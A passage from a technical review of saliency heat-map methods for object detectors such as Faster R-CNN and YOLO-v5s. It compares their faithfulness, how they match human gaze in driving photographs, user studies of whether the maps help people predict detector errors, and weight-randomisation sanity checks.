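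Here $n$ runs over boxes on the same object and $m$ over boxes on other objects, and both sums are repeated for every object. The cosine is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for two maps that share no heat. If the maps of two neighbouring pedestrians have a cosine of 0.9, the separation penalty is 2.3, compared with 0.22 for a cosine of 0.2.

The training improved the heat maps, though most of the gains were small. On CrowdHuman with FCOS, the share of heat inside other people's boxes fell from 56.9% to 51.3%, and the pointing game score rose from 95.5% to 97.3%. Participants in the user study picked the right person 94.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% without the training. The detectors' accuracy hardly changed.

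The maps became slightly less faithful. On COCO, the deletion score worsened from 72.68 to 74.45 and the insertion score from 50.33 to 46.66. Zhao and Chan see a trade-off, because a map that separates objects sharply can't include much context.

A detector may need context to find a half-hidden pedestrian. If only a head shows above a bonnet, the gap between two parked vans makes a person more likely. Odam-Train changes the detector itself, so it could produce a sharper map in two ways. The detector might stop using the gap, which would make the map accurate but might make the detector worse at finding this pedestrian. Or the detector might keep using the gap without the map showing it. The drop in the deletion and insertion scores fits the second possibility better, since both tests compare a map with the detector that produced it, but the drop is small and could have other causes.

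Engineers also can't use Odam-Train to explain a detector that is already on the road. They would have to retrain the detector to get clearer maps, and those maps would then explain a different detector from the one that made the mistake.

Separate maps are useful in crowds, where duplicate removal can delete a real pedestrian. Zhao and Chan changed this step so that it also compares the heat maps of overlapping boxes. If the correlation between two maps is 0.2 or less, the detector keeps both boxes despite the overlap. If it is above 0.8, the detector removes one of them even when the boxes overlap only a little.

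With this step and Odam-Train, Faster R-CNN found 68.2% of the people in CrowdHuman whose boxes overlapped heavily with someone else's, up from 64.2%, or about 860 more people out of 21,208. FCOS improved from 61.6% to 75.1%. The standard miss rate for Faster R-CNN, which also takes false detections into account, fell only from 43.2 to 42.8, and each image took about 50% longer to process. Still, the extra people found are evidence that the maps contain information about who was detected that the boxes alone don't.

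Xia and colleagues separate the maps without retraining the detector. From each object's ODAM map, they subtract the highest value that any other object's map has at the same place, and set negative results to zero:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat H_i - \max_{n \neq i} \hat H_n\big).$$

For two overlapping cows, ODAM's maps spilled from one onto the other, but the difference maps mostly didn't. In the deletion test on FCOS, the other objects kept 99.0% of their score with the difference maps, up from 96.1% with ODAM's maps, with almost no change for the explained object.

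A difference map shows less of the evidence for a detection than an ODAM map does, because it removes any evidence that two objects share. In a photograph of someone on a horse, Faster R-CNN relied on the rider's legs about equally for "person" and "horse", so the subtraction cancels them out. The same could happen with a cyclist, whose legs may be evidence for both the rider and the bicycle. An engineer who saw only the difference maps might conclude that the detector had not used the legs.

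### Another solution: Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM (SSGrad-CAM) also fixes the problem of heat on the wrong object, but it keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weights. It multiplies each weighted channel by a "space map", which shows where the gradients are large:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k \circ S_k\Big), \qquad S_k = \frac{|\partial Y / \partial A^k|}{\max |\partial Y / \partial A^k|}.$$

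In the row of four cells, the space map for channel 1 is 1 at the near car and 0 elsewhere, so the far car disappears. *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (SSGrad-CAM++; Yamauchi, 2024) improved the channel weights $w_k$. A plain average gives too little weight to patterns that cover a small area, so SSGrad-CAM++ uses only the positive gradients and weights them unequally, as Grad-CAM++ does. On a teddy bear, the older method highlighted little more than the nose, while SSGrad-CAM++ also highlighted the eyes and ears.

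The space map discards the sign of the gradient, so SSGrad-CAM, like Grad-CAM, can show evidence against a person as evidence for one. Suppose again that a leg shape has a gradient of 0.6 in the lower half of a pedestrian's box and −0.2 in the upper half. The average gradient is 0.2, and the space map's value in the upper half is 0.2 / 0.6, or ⅓. A leg shape with a value of 5 there lowers the "person" score by 1, but SSGrad-CAM adds 0.2 × 5 × ⅓ = 0.33 to the map. SSGrad-CAM++ also shows this leg shape as evidence for a person, because its weights come only from positive gradients.

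Even so, SSGrad-CAM++ did better than ODAM on Faster R-CNN. Yamauchi used a ResNet-50 backbone and COCO photographs, and tracked the probability of the predicted class:

| Method (Faster R-CNN) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game, boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.201 | 0.650 | 38.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.104 | 0.853 | 64.9% |
| D-RISE | 0.154 | 0.781 | 62.4% |
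| ODAM | 0.113 | 0.745 | 91.6% |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.055 | 0.942 | 98.1% |

These numbers are fractions and those from Zhao and Chan are percentages, but even on the same scale, Grad-CAM's deletion scores of 0.201 and 92.79 are far apart. One likely reason is that the tests remove different amounts of the image. A poor map can leave the score almost unchanged if the test stops after removing an area the size of the object, as the one by Xia and colleagues did, whereas the score ends near zero for every map if the test continues until the whole image is gone.

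Surprisingly, Grad-CAM++ did better than ODAM on both deletion and insertion in this table, even though it is class-specific and its hottest point was often on the wrong object. A map can apparently include irrelevant objects and still rank the relevant pixels fairly well. The wider spread of heat in Grad-CAM++ maps may also have helped on insertion.

In a larger comparison on Faster R-CNN with an FPN, Yamauchi and colleagues used 1,000 COCO detections and a score that also accounted for the box's position. ODAM did better this time, with 0.148 on deletion and 0.854 on insertion. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.166 and 0.860, and SSGrad-CAM++ was ahead of both with 0.126 and 0.900. Plain Grad-CAM was last again, with 0.293 and 0.648.

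The ranking of the two best methods, ODAM and SSGrad-CAM++, may depend on the detector or on who runs the test. On FCOS, Xia and colleagues, two of whom created ODAM, found the two methods almost level on deletion but ODAM far ahead on insertion, 46.06 to 26.86. The creator of SSGrad-CAM++ took part in both comparisons that SSGrad-CAM++ won. Plain Grad-CAM did worse than ODAM in all of these tests on correct detections.

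## Driving photographs: heat maps compared with where people look

Zhao and Chan tested ODAM on photographs of everyday scenes and crowds, not driving scenes. Liu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on driving photographs and compared its heat maps with where people looked while searching the same photographs for vehicles. In most of their insertion tests, people's gaze predicted the detector's behaviour better than any of the gradient-based heat maps did, although the people knew nothing about how the detector worked.

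### The gaze experiment

The photographs came from BDD-100K, a public collection of labelled driving images. Liu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN from scratch on 69,400 of them to find cars, trucks, buses, people and riders. They trained the one-stage detector YOLO-v5s on the same images. On 10,000 other images, each detector found about 76% of the labelled objects on average.

They then chose two test sets of 160 photographs at random. An eye tracker recorded 49 people looking at the first set and 27 looking at the second. Each person searched for cars, trucks and buses, pressed the space bar after finding them all, and then clicked on a blank screen where the vehicles had been. To make a gaze map, Liu and colleagues pooled everyone's fixations (the places where the eyes rested) and blurred them with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, or about one degree of vision.

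The people searched only for vehicles, but the formula for the heat maps adds up every detected object. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they left out pedestrians and riders. If they included them, heat correctly placed on a pedestrian would have made a map match where people looked less closely.

Pooling the fixations also hides differences between people. *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* found that some people explored driving scenes widely, while others focused more narrowly and did better. The features YOLO-v5s used were closer to the focused pattern, so a gaze map averaged over everyone may match a detector less well than a map from the best searchers.

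### What the heat maps looked like

Liu and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ with two methods of their own that use element-wise weighting. FullGrad-CAM is the same as ODAM without the blur, except that it adds up the maps of all the objects. FullGrad-CAM++ also sets negative gradients to zero, so that only features that raise a detection's score count:

$$S = \sum_m \mu\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big)\Big)$$

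Here $y^m$ is the class probability of detection $m$, and $\mu$ rescales each object's map to the range 0 to 1. Removing the inner ReLU gives FullGrad-CAM.

The Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps had many bright areas away from the detected objects, as one would expect from averaging the gradients. RoI pooling also broke the Faster R-CNN maps up into grid-like patterns.

These are the correlations with gaze and the insertion scores for Faster R-CNN on the first test set, where 122 of the 160 photographs had a vehicle partly hidden behind something else. Higher is better in every column.

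| Method | Gaze correlation, vehicle partly hidden | Gaze correlation, none hidden | Insertion, vehicle partly hidden | Insertion, none hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.168 | 0.199 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| FullGrad-CAM | 0.425 | 0.496 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| FullGrad-CAM++ | 0.517 | 0.592 | 0.060 | 0.044 |

The plain Grad-CAM maps were almost unrelated to where people looked. If AVL's XAI-Interpreter took its features from the backbone, as Liu and colleagues did, its users may have seen similar maps.

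A low correlation with gaze doesn't prove that a map is wrong, but plain Grad-CAM's insertion scores were also close to zero.

### Why gaze maps did better

Liu and colleagues started the insertion test from a black image and filled the removed areas in the deletion test with random colours. Both tests ran in 100 steps and stopped once the changed area was as large as all the detected boxes combined.

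Gaze maps beat the gradient maps in most of the insertion tests and in the deletion test on YOLO-v5s. FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++ beat gaze maps in the deletion test on Faster R-CNN, but Liu and colleagues give this exception little weight because fragmented maps can distort deletion scores.

They conclude that detectors and people probably use similar features to find vehicles, and that the gradient maps do not capture those features. This is possible, since wheels and windscreens are good evidence of a car for both, and the detector learned from boxes that people had labelled.

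But a smooth blob centred on each object might do well in an insertion test whichever parts of the object the detector used. Suppose a detector recognises a car by its wheels and number plate. A gaze map has a round patch over the car, so the test soon restores a solid piece of the car. A fragmented map that correctly marked the wheels and plate would restore a few small, separate pieces on a black background. The detector's training data had no pictures like that, so it might not respond. The gaze map would then score higher without showing that the detector used the wheels and plate.

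Liu and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they added blurring to their method for Faster R-CNN, the insertion score rose from 0.056 to 0.132 and the deletion score fell from 0.776 to 0.669, so the maps looked more faithful on the insertion test and less faithful on the deletion test. Blurring can remove noise from a map, but it can't add information about the detector. If fragments are a reason to distrust the deletion scores, they are also a reason to distrust the insertion scores, because fragments may have helped the gaze maps score higher on that test.

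In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that, for YOLO-v5s, FullGrad-CAM did better than gaze maps when they deleted only a small part of the image, but gaze maps did better when they deleted more. Apparently, FullGrad-CAM located a few spots that mattered a lot to the detector, while the gaze maps did better later because they covered the rest of each vehicle.

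With image classifiers, gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that classifiers and people use different features. But Grad-CAM maps of a classifier are usually smooth blobs too, so smoothness would have given gaze maps no advantage.

As a control, Liu and colleagues could have drawn a round blob in the middle of every detected box, using neither gradients nor data from people, and run the same tests. If those blobs had scored as well as the gaze maps, we could conclude very little from the tests about whether people and detectors use the same features.

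### Does a human-looking map tend to be faithful?

Liu and colleagues also checked whether maps more similar to human gaze were more faithful. For FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++ on Faster R-CNN, the correlation between a map's similarity to gaze and its insertion score was 0.09, so similarity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the scores. Similarity was not significantly correlated with deletion (−0.04). For YOLO-v5s, the correlations were 0.18 for insertion and −0.03 for deletion.

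The 0.09 was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the p-value may be too low. It fits a sample of about 640 maps, which would be two for each of the 320 photographs. Two maps of the same photograph aren't independent, and treating them as if they were makes a result look more certain than it is.

If one heat map highlights a car's windscreen and another highlights the kerb beside it, an engineer can't tell which is more faithful just by looking at them.

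Researchers nevertheless test explanations by how closely they match human gaze. In *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, Karim, Li and Qin (2020) applied Grad-CAM to a network that predicts crashes from dashcam video. They compared the maps with the gaze of 12 volunteers who watched 100 short clips. At the points where people looked, the heat was on average 1.23 standard deviations above the map's mean. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM produced high-quality explanations.

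A fixed patch of heat over the road ahead would probably also score above zero on this measure, because people watching a driving video mostly look there. Karim and colleagues report that their network anticipated accidents better than people did. If it did so by using something people overlook, a faithful map would highlight places where nobody was looking, which would lower its score.

Whether a heat map resembles human gaze depends on what the people were doing. *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data* compared layers of YOLO-v5s with gaze during different tasks. The backbone resembled the gaze of people just looking at the picture, while the neck, a later part of the network, resembled the gaze of people searching for objects. Liu and colleagues took their Faster R-CNN maps from the backbone but compared them with the gaze of people who were searching.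 If Faster R-CNN is like YOLO-v5s in this respect, some of the mismatch could come from the choice of layer.

### Fitting the heat maps to human gaze

Liu and colleagues then designed a method called HAG-XAI (human attention-guided explainable AI), which adjusts the heat maps to look more like gaze. It starts from element-wise weighting and has only eight adjustable numbers. Four of them set how much positive and negative values count, through the function

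$$\varphi(x) = a^{+}\max(x, 0) + a^{-}\min(x, 0).$$

The gradients and the feature values each have their own pair of slopes, $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$. The function $\varphi$ is a ReLU when the slopes are 1 and 0, and the absolute value when they are 1 and −1. The other four numbers set the width and strength of two Gaussian blurs, one for the gradients and one for the finished map.

HAG-XAI also gives every object the same total heat, because people searching a scene pay more attention to small objects than to large ones. If the heat is spread evenly over 100 cells for a nearby lorry and 4 cells for a distant car, each of the car's cells is 25 times as hot as each of the lorry's.

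Training adjusts the eight numbers to make the heat maps match the gaze maps as closely as possible, and leaves the detector unchanged. For Faster R-CNN, the gradients needed no blurring, but the finished heat map needed a wide blur to smooth out the grid patterns.

Liu and colleagues tested what each part of the method contributed. Here are some of the versions they tried on Faster R-CNN (higher is better in every column):

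| Version | Gaze correlation | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three parts | 0.535 | 0.056 | 0.776 |
| Blurring only | 0.640 | 0.132 | 0.669 |
| Blurring and equal heat per object | 0.718 | 0.131 | 0.677 |
| Blurring, equal heat and adjustable slopes | 0.720 | 0.129 | 0.670 |

Blurring produced the whole improvement in the insertion score. Giving each object equal heat made the maps more similar to where people looked but didn't make them more faithful, and the adjustable slopes made almost no difference. An engineer could probably have got most of the benefit by blurring the maps, without recording anyone's eye movements.

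Fitting heat maps to where people look could hide errors that a person wouldn't make. With the detector that finds pedestrians by the stripes of zebra crossings, for example, a method trained to match human gaze may dim the stripes, because people looking for pedestrians look at the pedestrians themselves.

This danger is limited because HAG-XAI has only eight settings, which are the same for every photograph, so it can't memorise where people looked in a particular one. If the detector has large gradients on the crossing, some heat will still appear there, whereas a large neural network trained to imitate gaze could remove it completely.

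But HAG-XAI could make the fault harder to see. Its final blur started with a standard deviation of about 1.7 cells, and training widened it for Faster R-CNN. At 16 pixels per cell, even the starting blur would spread heat from the stripes onto the legs of someone standing on them. The engineer would see heat around a pedestrian and might not suspect the crossing.

The learned slopes also turned negative gradients positive. Features that lowered a "car" score therefore showed up as heat, just like features that raised it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this evidence against an object is a useful part of the explanation. It may be, but the finished map doesn't distinguish it from evidence for the object.

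Liu and colleagues acknowledge that features people don't use may also belong in a faithful explanation, and leave this for future work. They could test it by training a detector to rely on a marker planted at the roadside, then checking whether the fitted map still highlights the marker.

In the 2024 journal version of the study, Liu and colleagues also measured users' trust. For detectors, HAG-XAI improved plausibility, faithfulness and trust. For image classifiers, it improved plausibility and trust but made the maps less faithful. The most worrying result is that people trusted the more human-looking maps more in both cases, so their trust didn't show whether the maps had become more faithful.

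### Why Grad-CAM did better on COCO

On everyday photographs from COCO, Liu and colleagues found that Grad-CAM scored clearly better than FullGrad-CAM on both deletion (0.741 compared with 0.521) and insertion (0.109 compared with 0.004). It also scored better when they explained one randomly chosen object per photograph. This seems to contradict Zhao and Chan, who found that ODAM, which uses element-wise weighting as FullGrad-CAM does, was far more faithful than Grad-CAM.

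The COCO results appear to come from YOLO-v5s, not Faster R-CNN. The tables don't name the detector, but the overall scores match those in the shorter paper by Liu and colleagues, which presents results only for YOLO-v5s.

The YOLO-v5s heat maps use the last convolutional layer of the whole network, where the gradient for one detection covers only a small area. Element-wise weighting therefore highlights only a few cells, and the detector rarely finds anything when only those cells are restored on a black background. Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the heat over a wider area.

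ODAM avoids this problem by blurring the gradients. HAG-XAI also combines element-wise weighting with blurring, and it beat Grad-CAM on the same COCO photographs, scoring 0.756 on deletion and 0.133 on insertion. These results suggest that element-wise weighting needs some blurring on this detector, not that averaging over the whole image is better.

### Can people predict the detector's mistakes?

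A good explanation should help an engineer predict when a detector will fail. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of this for driving scenes, an experiment with 68 people aged 18 to 30. The experiment used YOLO-v5s and photographs of unusual situations on real roads.

Participants marked the vehicles they expected the detector to find and the places where they expected it to report a vehicle that wasn't there. They also saw vehicles the detector had found, each partly covered by a block of noise, and judged whether the noise would change the detector's output.

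Participants then studied 32 photographs with coloured boxes around the detector's hits, misses and false alarms. One group could also switch to a FullGrad-CAM++ heat map. Afterwards, everyone repeated the prediction tasks on new photographs.

Both groups got better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering part of a vehicle, but not at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss. The heat maps made no significant difference to any of these results, so seeing the detector's successes and failures was just as useful without them.

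Qi and colleagues planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small benefit. The maps may also have been poor. In Liu and colleagues' tests, FullGrad-CAM++ scored only about 0.01 on insertion for YOLO-v5s. A more faithful map might have helped more.

Qi and colleagues offer another explanation, that people already look at the features the detector uses. During training, participants looked at similar places with or without heat maps. Their gaze was also about as faithful to the detector as the maps were, and the two tended to score well on the same photographs (a correlation of 0.79 in the first task). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores could depend on the strength of the original detections, as Florez-Zela found for deletion tests.

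If Qi and colleagues are right, making heat maps look more like human gaze would make them less useful to an engineer. A map that highlights a car's windscreen and wheels confirms what the engineer already assumed. The heat maps for images of doctors and nurses were useful because they highlighted hairstyles, which the researchers didn't want the classifier to use.

The failure to predict misses is less surprising, since there is normally no heat map for a vehicle the detector didn't find. But misses are the mistakes that matter most on a road. Participants also stopped assuming that the detector would perform as they did, but their new expectations were no more accurate.

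These participants came from a local university and weren't engineers debugging a detector they had built. An engineer might get more from a heat map by using it to choose what to test next, which the experiment didn't allow. Still, the result fits *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of user studies with heat maps for image classifiers. It found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while factors related to the explanation had surprisingly little effect.

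Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied remote assistants, the people who help a self-driving car when it gets stuck. In an online experiment, 114 people in four groups watched simulated video with boxes around the detected objects, what Brandt and colleagues call "saliency mapping", both, or neither. The groups gave similar ratings, between 3.08 and 3.18 out of 5, of how well they understood the system and could predict it.

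The name "saliency maps" is misleading, because these maps coloured each pedestrian or vehicle entirely red or yellow. Such colouring doesn't show which parts of an object a detector used, although Brandt and colleagues describe the coloured pixels as the ones the algorithm used to identify the object. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about Grad-CAM.

### An explanation that did help a driver

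Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested a different kind of explanation in a real car. They changed the last part of a planner so that it had to score each possible path using concepts such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle". A screen showed a safety driver the probability of each concept.

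The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the screen showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. A heat map of a detected cone would have encouraged the driver's mistake.

In another test, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had not taken the cyclist into account and had chosen paths that would have hit them. Separate safety rules had stopped the car. A perfectly faithful heat map of the detection could have highlighted the cyclist and given the driver a false sense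 of security.

On test data, the concepts had a precision of 23%, meaning that most of those the network reported didn't describe the road correctly. They could still explain the planner's choice, because the planner used them to make it.

Kenny and colleagues also showed the events to 120 people online. Those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's original, mistaken beliefs (average rating 3.37) than those who saw a generic explanation (5.46). This shows that people accepted the explanations, but they might have accepted a convincing false one too. The road test with the cone is better evidence because the explanation would have looked wrong if the car had driven on once the cone was gone.

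## Randomising the detector's weights

A heat map that neatly covers a car might reflect what the detector learned about cars, or only the outlines in the photograph. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, also traces cars neatly and needs no training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular kinds of heat map looked strikingly like an edge detector's output, and they designed a test to find out which kinds depend on the network at all.

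The test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the heat map for the same image. If the map barely changes, it can't have been explaining what the network learned.

### How Grad-CAM did on classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an ImageNet classifier in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise which label went with which picture.

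The Grad-CAM maps changed, which Adebayo and colleagues count as a pass. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. For one X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages, a trained network and a completely random one produced virtually indistinguishable maps. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, also failed. The workers in the original trust study saw Guided Grad-CAM maps, so much of the fine detail that impressed them would probably have appeared even if the network had never been trained.

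Grad-CAM did less well on one of the measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{c + 2\,m_A m_B}{c + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{d + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{d + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is a patch's average, $v$ its variance, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ the covariance of the two patches, and $c$ and $d$ are small constants. On this measure, Grad-CAM's similarity stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are blank over large areas, and two blank patches have an SSIM of 1.

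Rank correlations give a clearer result. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports them for a crop disease classifier, averaged over 40 images of apple plants. SmoothGrad, the other method in the comparison, averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
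| Classifier and last few feature blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar result for 565 ImageNet photographs. When every layer was randomised, Grad-CAM was among the methods whose similarity stayed closest to zero on convolutional classifiers.

### Why a random network can still highlight the car

The 0.39 in the first row of the table isn't surprising, because randomising the layers after the feature map changes Grad-CAM's channel weights but not the features.

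In the earlier toy example, the channel for leg shapes had a weight of 0.3, the channel for road markings had a weight of −0.2, and the top right cell was the hottest. Random weights of 0.2 and 0.1 would leave the top right cell hottest, at 0.8. Weights of −0.2 and 0.1 would move the peak to the top left, and two negative weights would make the whole map blank. The features still limit where heat can appear, because a patch of plain sky with zeros in both channels would be blank whatever the weights.

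Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove a related result in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If one group of features is five times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total, there is only about a 6% chance that the weak group's total is higher. Strong features therefore tend to dominate the output, and usually the heat map, even when the layers above them are random.

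*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tests a detector that combines several cameras. The researchers kept its trained backbone and randomised the transformer that turns the backbone's features into detections. The maps became very noisy but still had some highlights on relevant objects. The researchers conclude that the maps are sensitive to the transformer's weights, which seems right. However, the remaining highlights also show that a map can highlight an object even when the part of the detector that makes the detections is untrained.

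### Objections to the test

Binder and colleagues also show that noise does very well on this test. If a method produced random speckle, the covariance between its maps before and after randomisation would be about zero, so the SSIM would be too. The method would appear highly sensitive to the weights, even though its maps contained no information about the network.

This worry applies in practice because pixel gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues randomised the weights, but much better when they blurred the patches it rated highest and measured the fall in the class score. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map changes, not to rank the methods that pass.

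Randomising a layer's weights sometimes has little effect on a network's output, and a map that changed completely would then be wrong. Many networks, including the ResNet backbones common in Faster R-CNN, have skip connections that carry features past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed similar, and so did the maps.

The test's result also depends on the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a photograph contains a single object in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, so similar maps would not be evidence against the method. They joined pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation,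 which had failed the earlier test, passed this one because its maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one.

I think this objection matters less for driving photographs, which usually contain many objects. But it means a good method could fail a test on close-ups of single cars.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes to the weight-randomisation test. The first averages out noise by sampling. The second replaces the similarity measure with a check of whether the maps become more complex once the network's weights are random.

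### Three detectors and four methods

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the test to Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. Integrated gradients adds up each pixel's gradients as the image fades in, usually from black, and multiplies the total by the pixel's value.

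Grad-CAM was not among the four methods, so the results bear on it only indirectly.

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the maps from each trained detector with those from a completely random detector on 15 COCO images, judging six criteria by eye. A method gained a point if the random detector's map had a different texture, had a different range of values, or highlighted more than one object. It lost a point if that map looked like the output of an edge detector, highlighted only the object being explained, or contained artefacts such as a checkerboard. The opposite finding on any criterion reversed the sign, and a method that gained at least one point got another for passing. The maximum was 7, and each failed criterion lowered the score by two points.

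| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad changed none of these scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the method. That fits the results for EfficientDet-D0 and SSD, but Faster R-CNN's scores differed by four points between methods, more than the gap between any two detectors under integrated gradients.

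The perfect scores for EfficientDet-D0 may also be a result of noisy maps. Guided backpropagation differs from ordinary gradients only in how it treats ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that the method therefore acts like plain gradients on this detector and produces noisy maps. Binder and colleagues found that this kind of test favours such maps. The scores are therefore weak evidence that EfficientDet-D0 is easier to explain than Faster R-CNN, though it may be.

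### The checkerboard

When Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised Faster R-CNN, its maps developed a checkerboard pattern. They attribute such patterns to known artefacts of gradients in convolutional networks. For example, if a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the others under only one. The gradients at the first kind of pixel add up two contributions, whatever the weights are. (Liu and colleagues saw grid patterns on driving photographs too, but blamed RoI pooling.)

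The checkerboard raised the SSIM between the maps from the trained and random detectors. For example, if a row of four pixels has the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 in one map and 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7 in the other, the SSIM is 0.92 when the small constants in the formula are ignored. If the second map had the same values in the order 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, the covariance and the SSIM would both be zero.

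So two maps can score as similar because they share a fine grid, even if the heat has moved to another part of the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues observed this with guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN, where the centre of the pattern shifted but the SSIM stayed high. The SSIM therefore understated how much the maps had changed. The grid is still a fault in the explanation, because a pattern that appears without training can't show what the detector learned.

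Grad-CAM should largely avoid this fault, because it stops at the feature map and averages away any grid in the gradients.

### Passing and failing at once

Padmanabhan and colleagues state that all the methods pass the randomisation test for detectors, but elsewhere they write that Faster R-CNN fails it and that the explanations for SSD are insensitive to random weights.

The scoring rule explains part of the contradiction. A method passes if it gains a point on any one of the six criteria, and a change in the range of values is enough. Almost any random network will produce gradients of a different size. Guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN therefore passes with a score of 1, despite failing three criteria. The statements that Faster R-CNN fails the test seem to be based on a stricter standard, closer to what an engineer would want.

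They also conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the random-weights and shuffled-labels tests. But they ran the second test only on a version of SSD, using sonar images of underwater rubbish. The maps from the correctly trained SSD and the one trained on random labels differed, although for some objects only in texture and strength. In the published examples, the peak values differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. Rescaling gave both maps a peak of 1, so an engineer looking only at the colours would have missed the largest difference.

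### Smaller checks, and the missing one

Zhao and Chan checked ODAM by comparing its maps for "person" detections from a trained and an untrained detector, using a single figure and no similarity score. The untrained detector's predictions were completely wrong and the maps changed with them, so Zhao and Chan conclude that ODAM relies on the detector's weights.

ODAM's formula makes this likely, but the check hardly tests it. The two detectors predicted different boxes, so a method that coloured each predicted box red would also have produced different maps.

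*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* reports, also without numbers, that random weights made the D-RISE maps unintelligible. D-RISE was almost certain to pass this test because it uses only the detector's outputs. The researchers used Grad-CAM as a baseline in other experiments but don't report this test for it. Yamauchi and colleagues show a similar example in which their patch-based method picked uninformative patches when DETR's weights were random.

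Nobody seems to have published a randomisation test of plain Grad-CAM on Faster R-CNN. The closest is by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), who tested *G-CAME*, their variant of Grad-CAM with the bell-shaped mask, on the one-stage detector YOLOX. They explain that in most one-stage detectors the gradient of one prediction sits at a single cell of the last feature map, and they centre the mask there. If the engineer kept explaining the same output, randomising the weights wouldn't move that cell, so the heat would stay near the object even in a detector that had learned nothing.

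The missing test would take little effort to run. An engineer would fix the box around one pedestrian, then randomise the last layer, the rest of the second stage, and finally the backbone, recomputing the heat map for that box's "person" score after each step. If the box were not fixed, a randomised proposal stage would propose different boxes, and that alone would change the maps.

I expect Grad-CAM to pass this test, since it did on classifiers. I also expect some heat to remain on cars and pedestrians until the engineer randomises the backbone, because a trained backbone responds strongly to them.

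### What a pass would establish

Passing the randomisation test would show that the map depends on the detector's learned weights. A faithful map must depend on them, because they determine which parts of the image the detector uses. But *Playing the network backward* warns that sensitivity to the weights doesn't imply faithfulness. For example, Grad-CAM passed the test on classifiers, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlighted animals in a part of the picture that could not affect the output.

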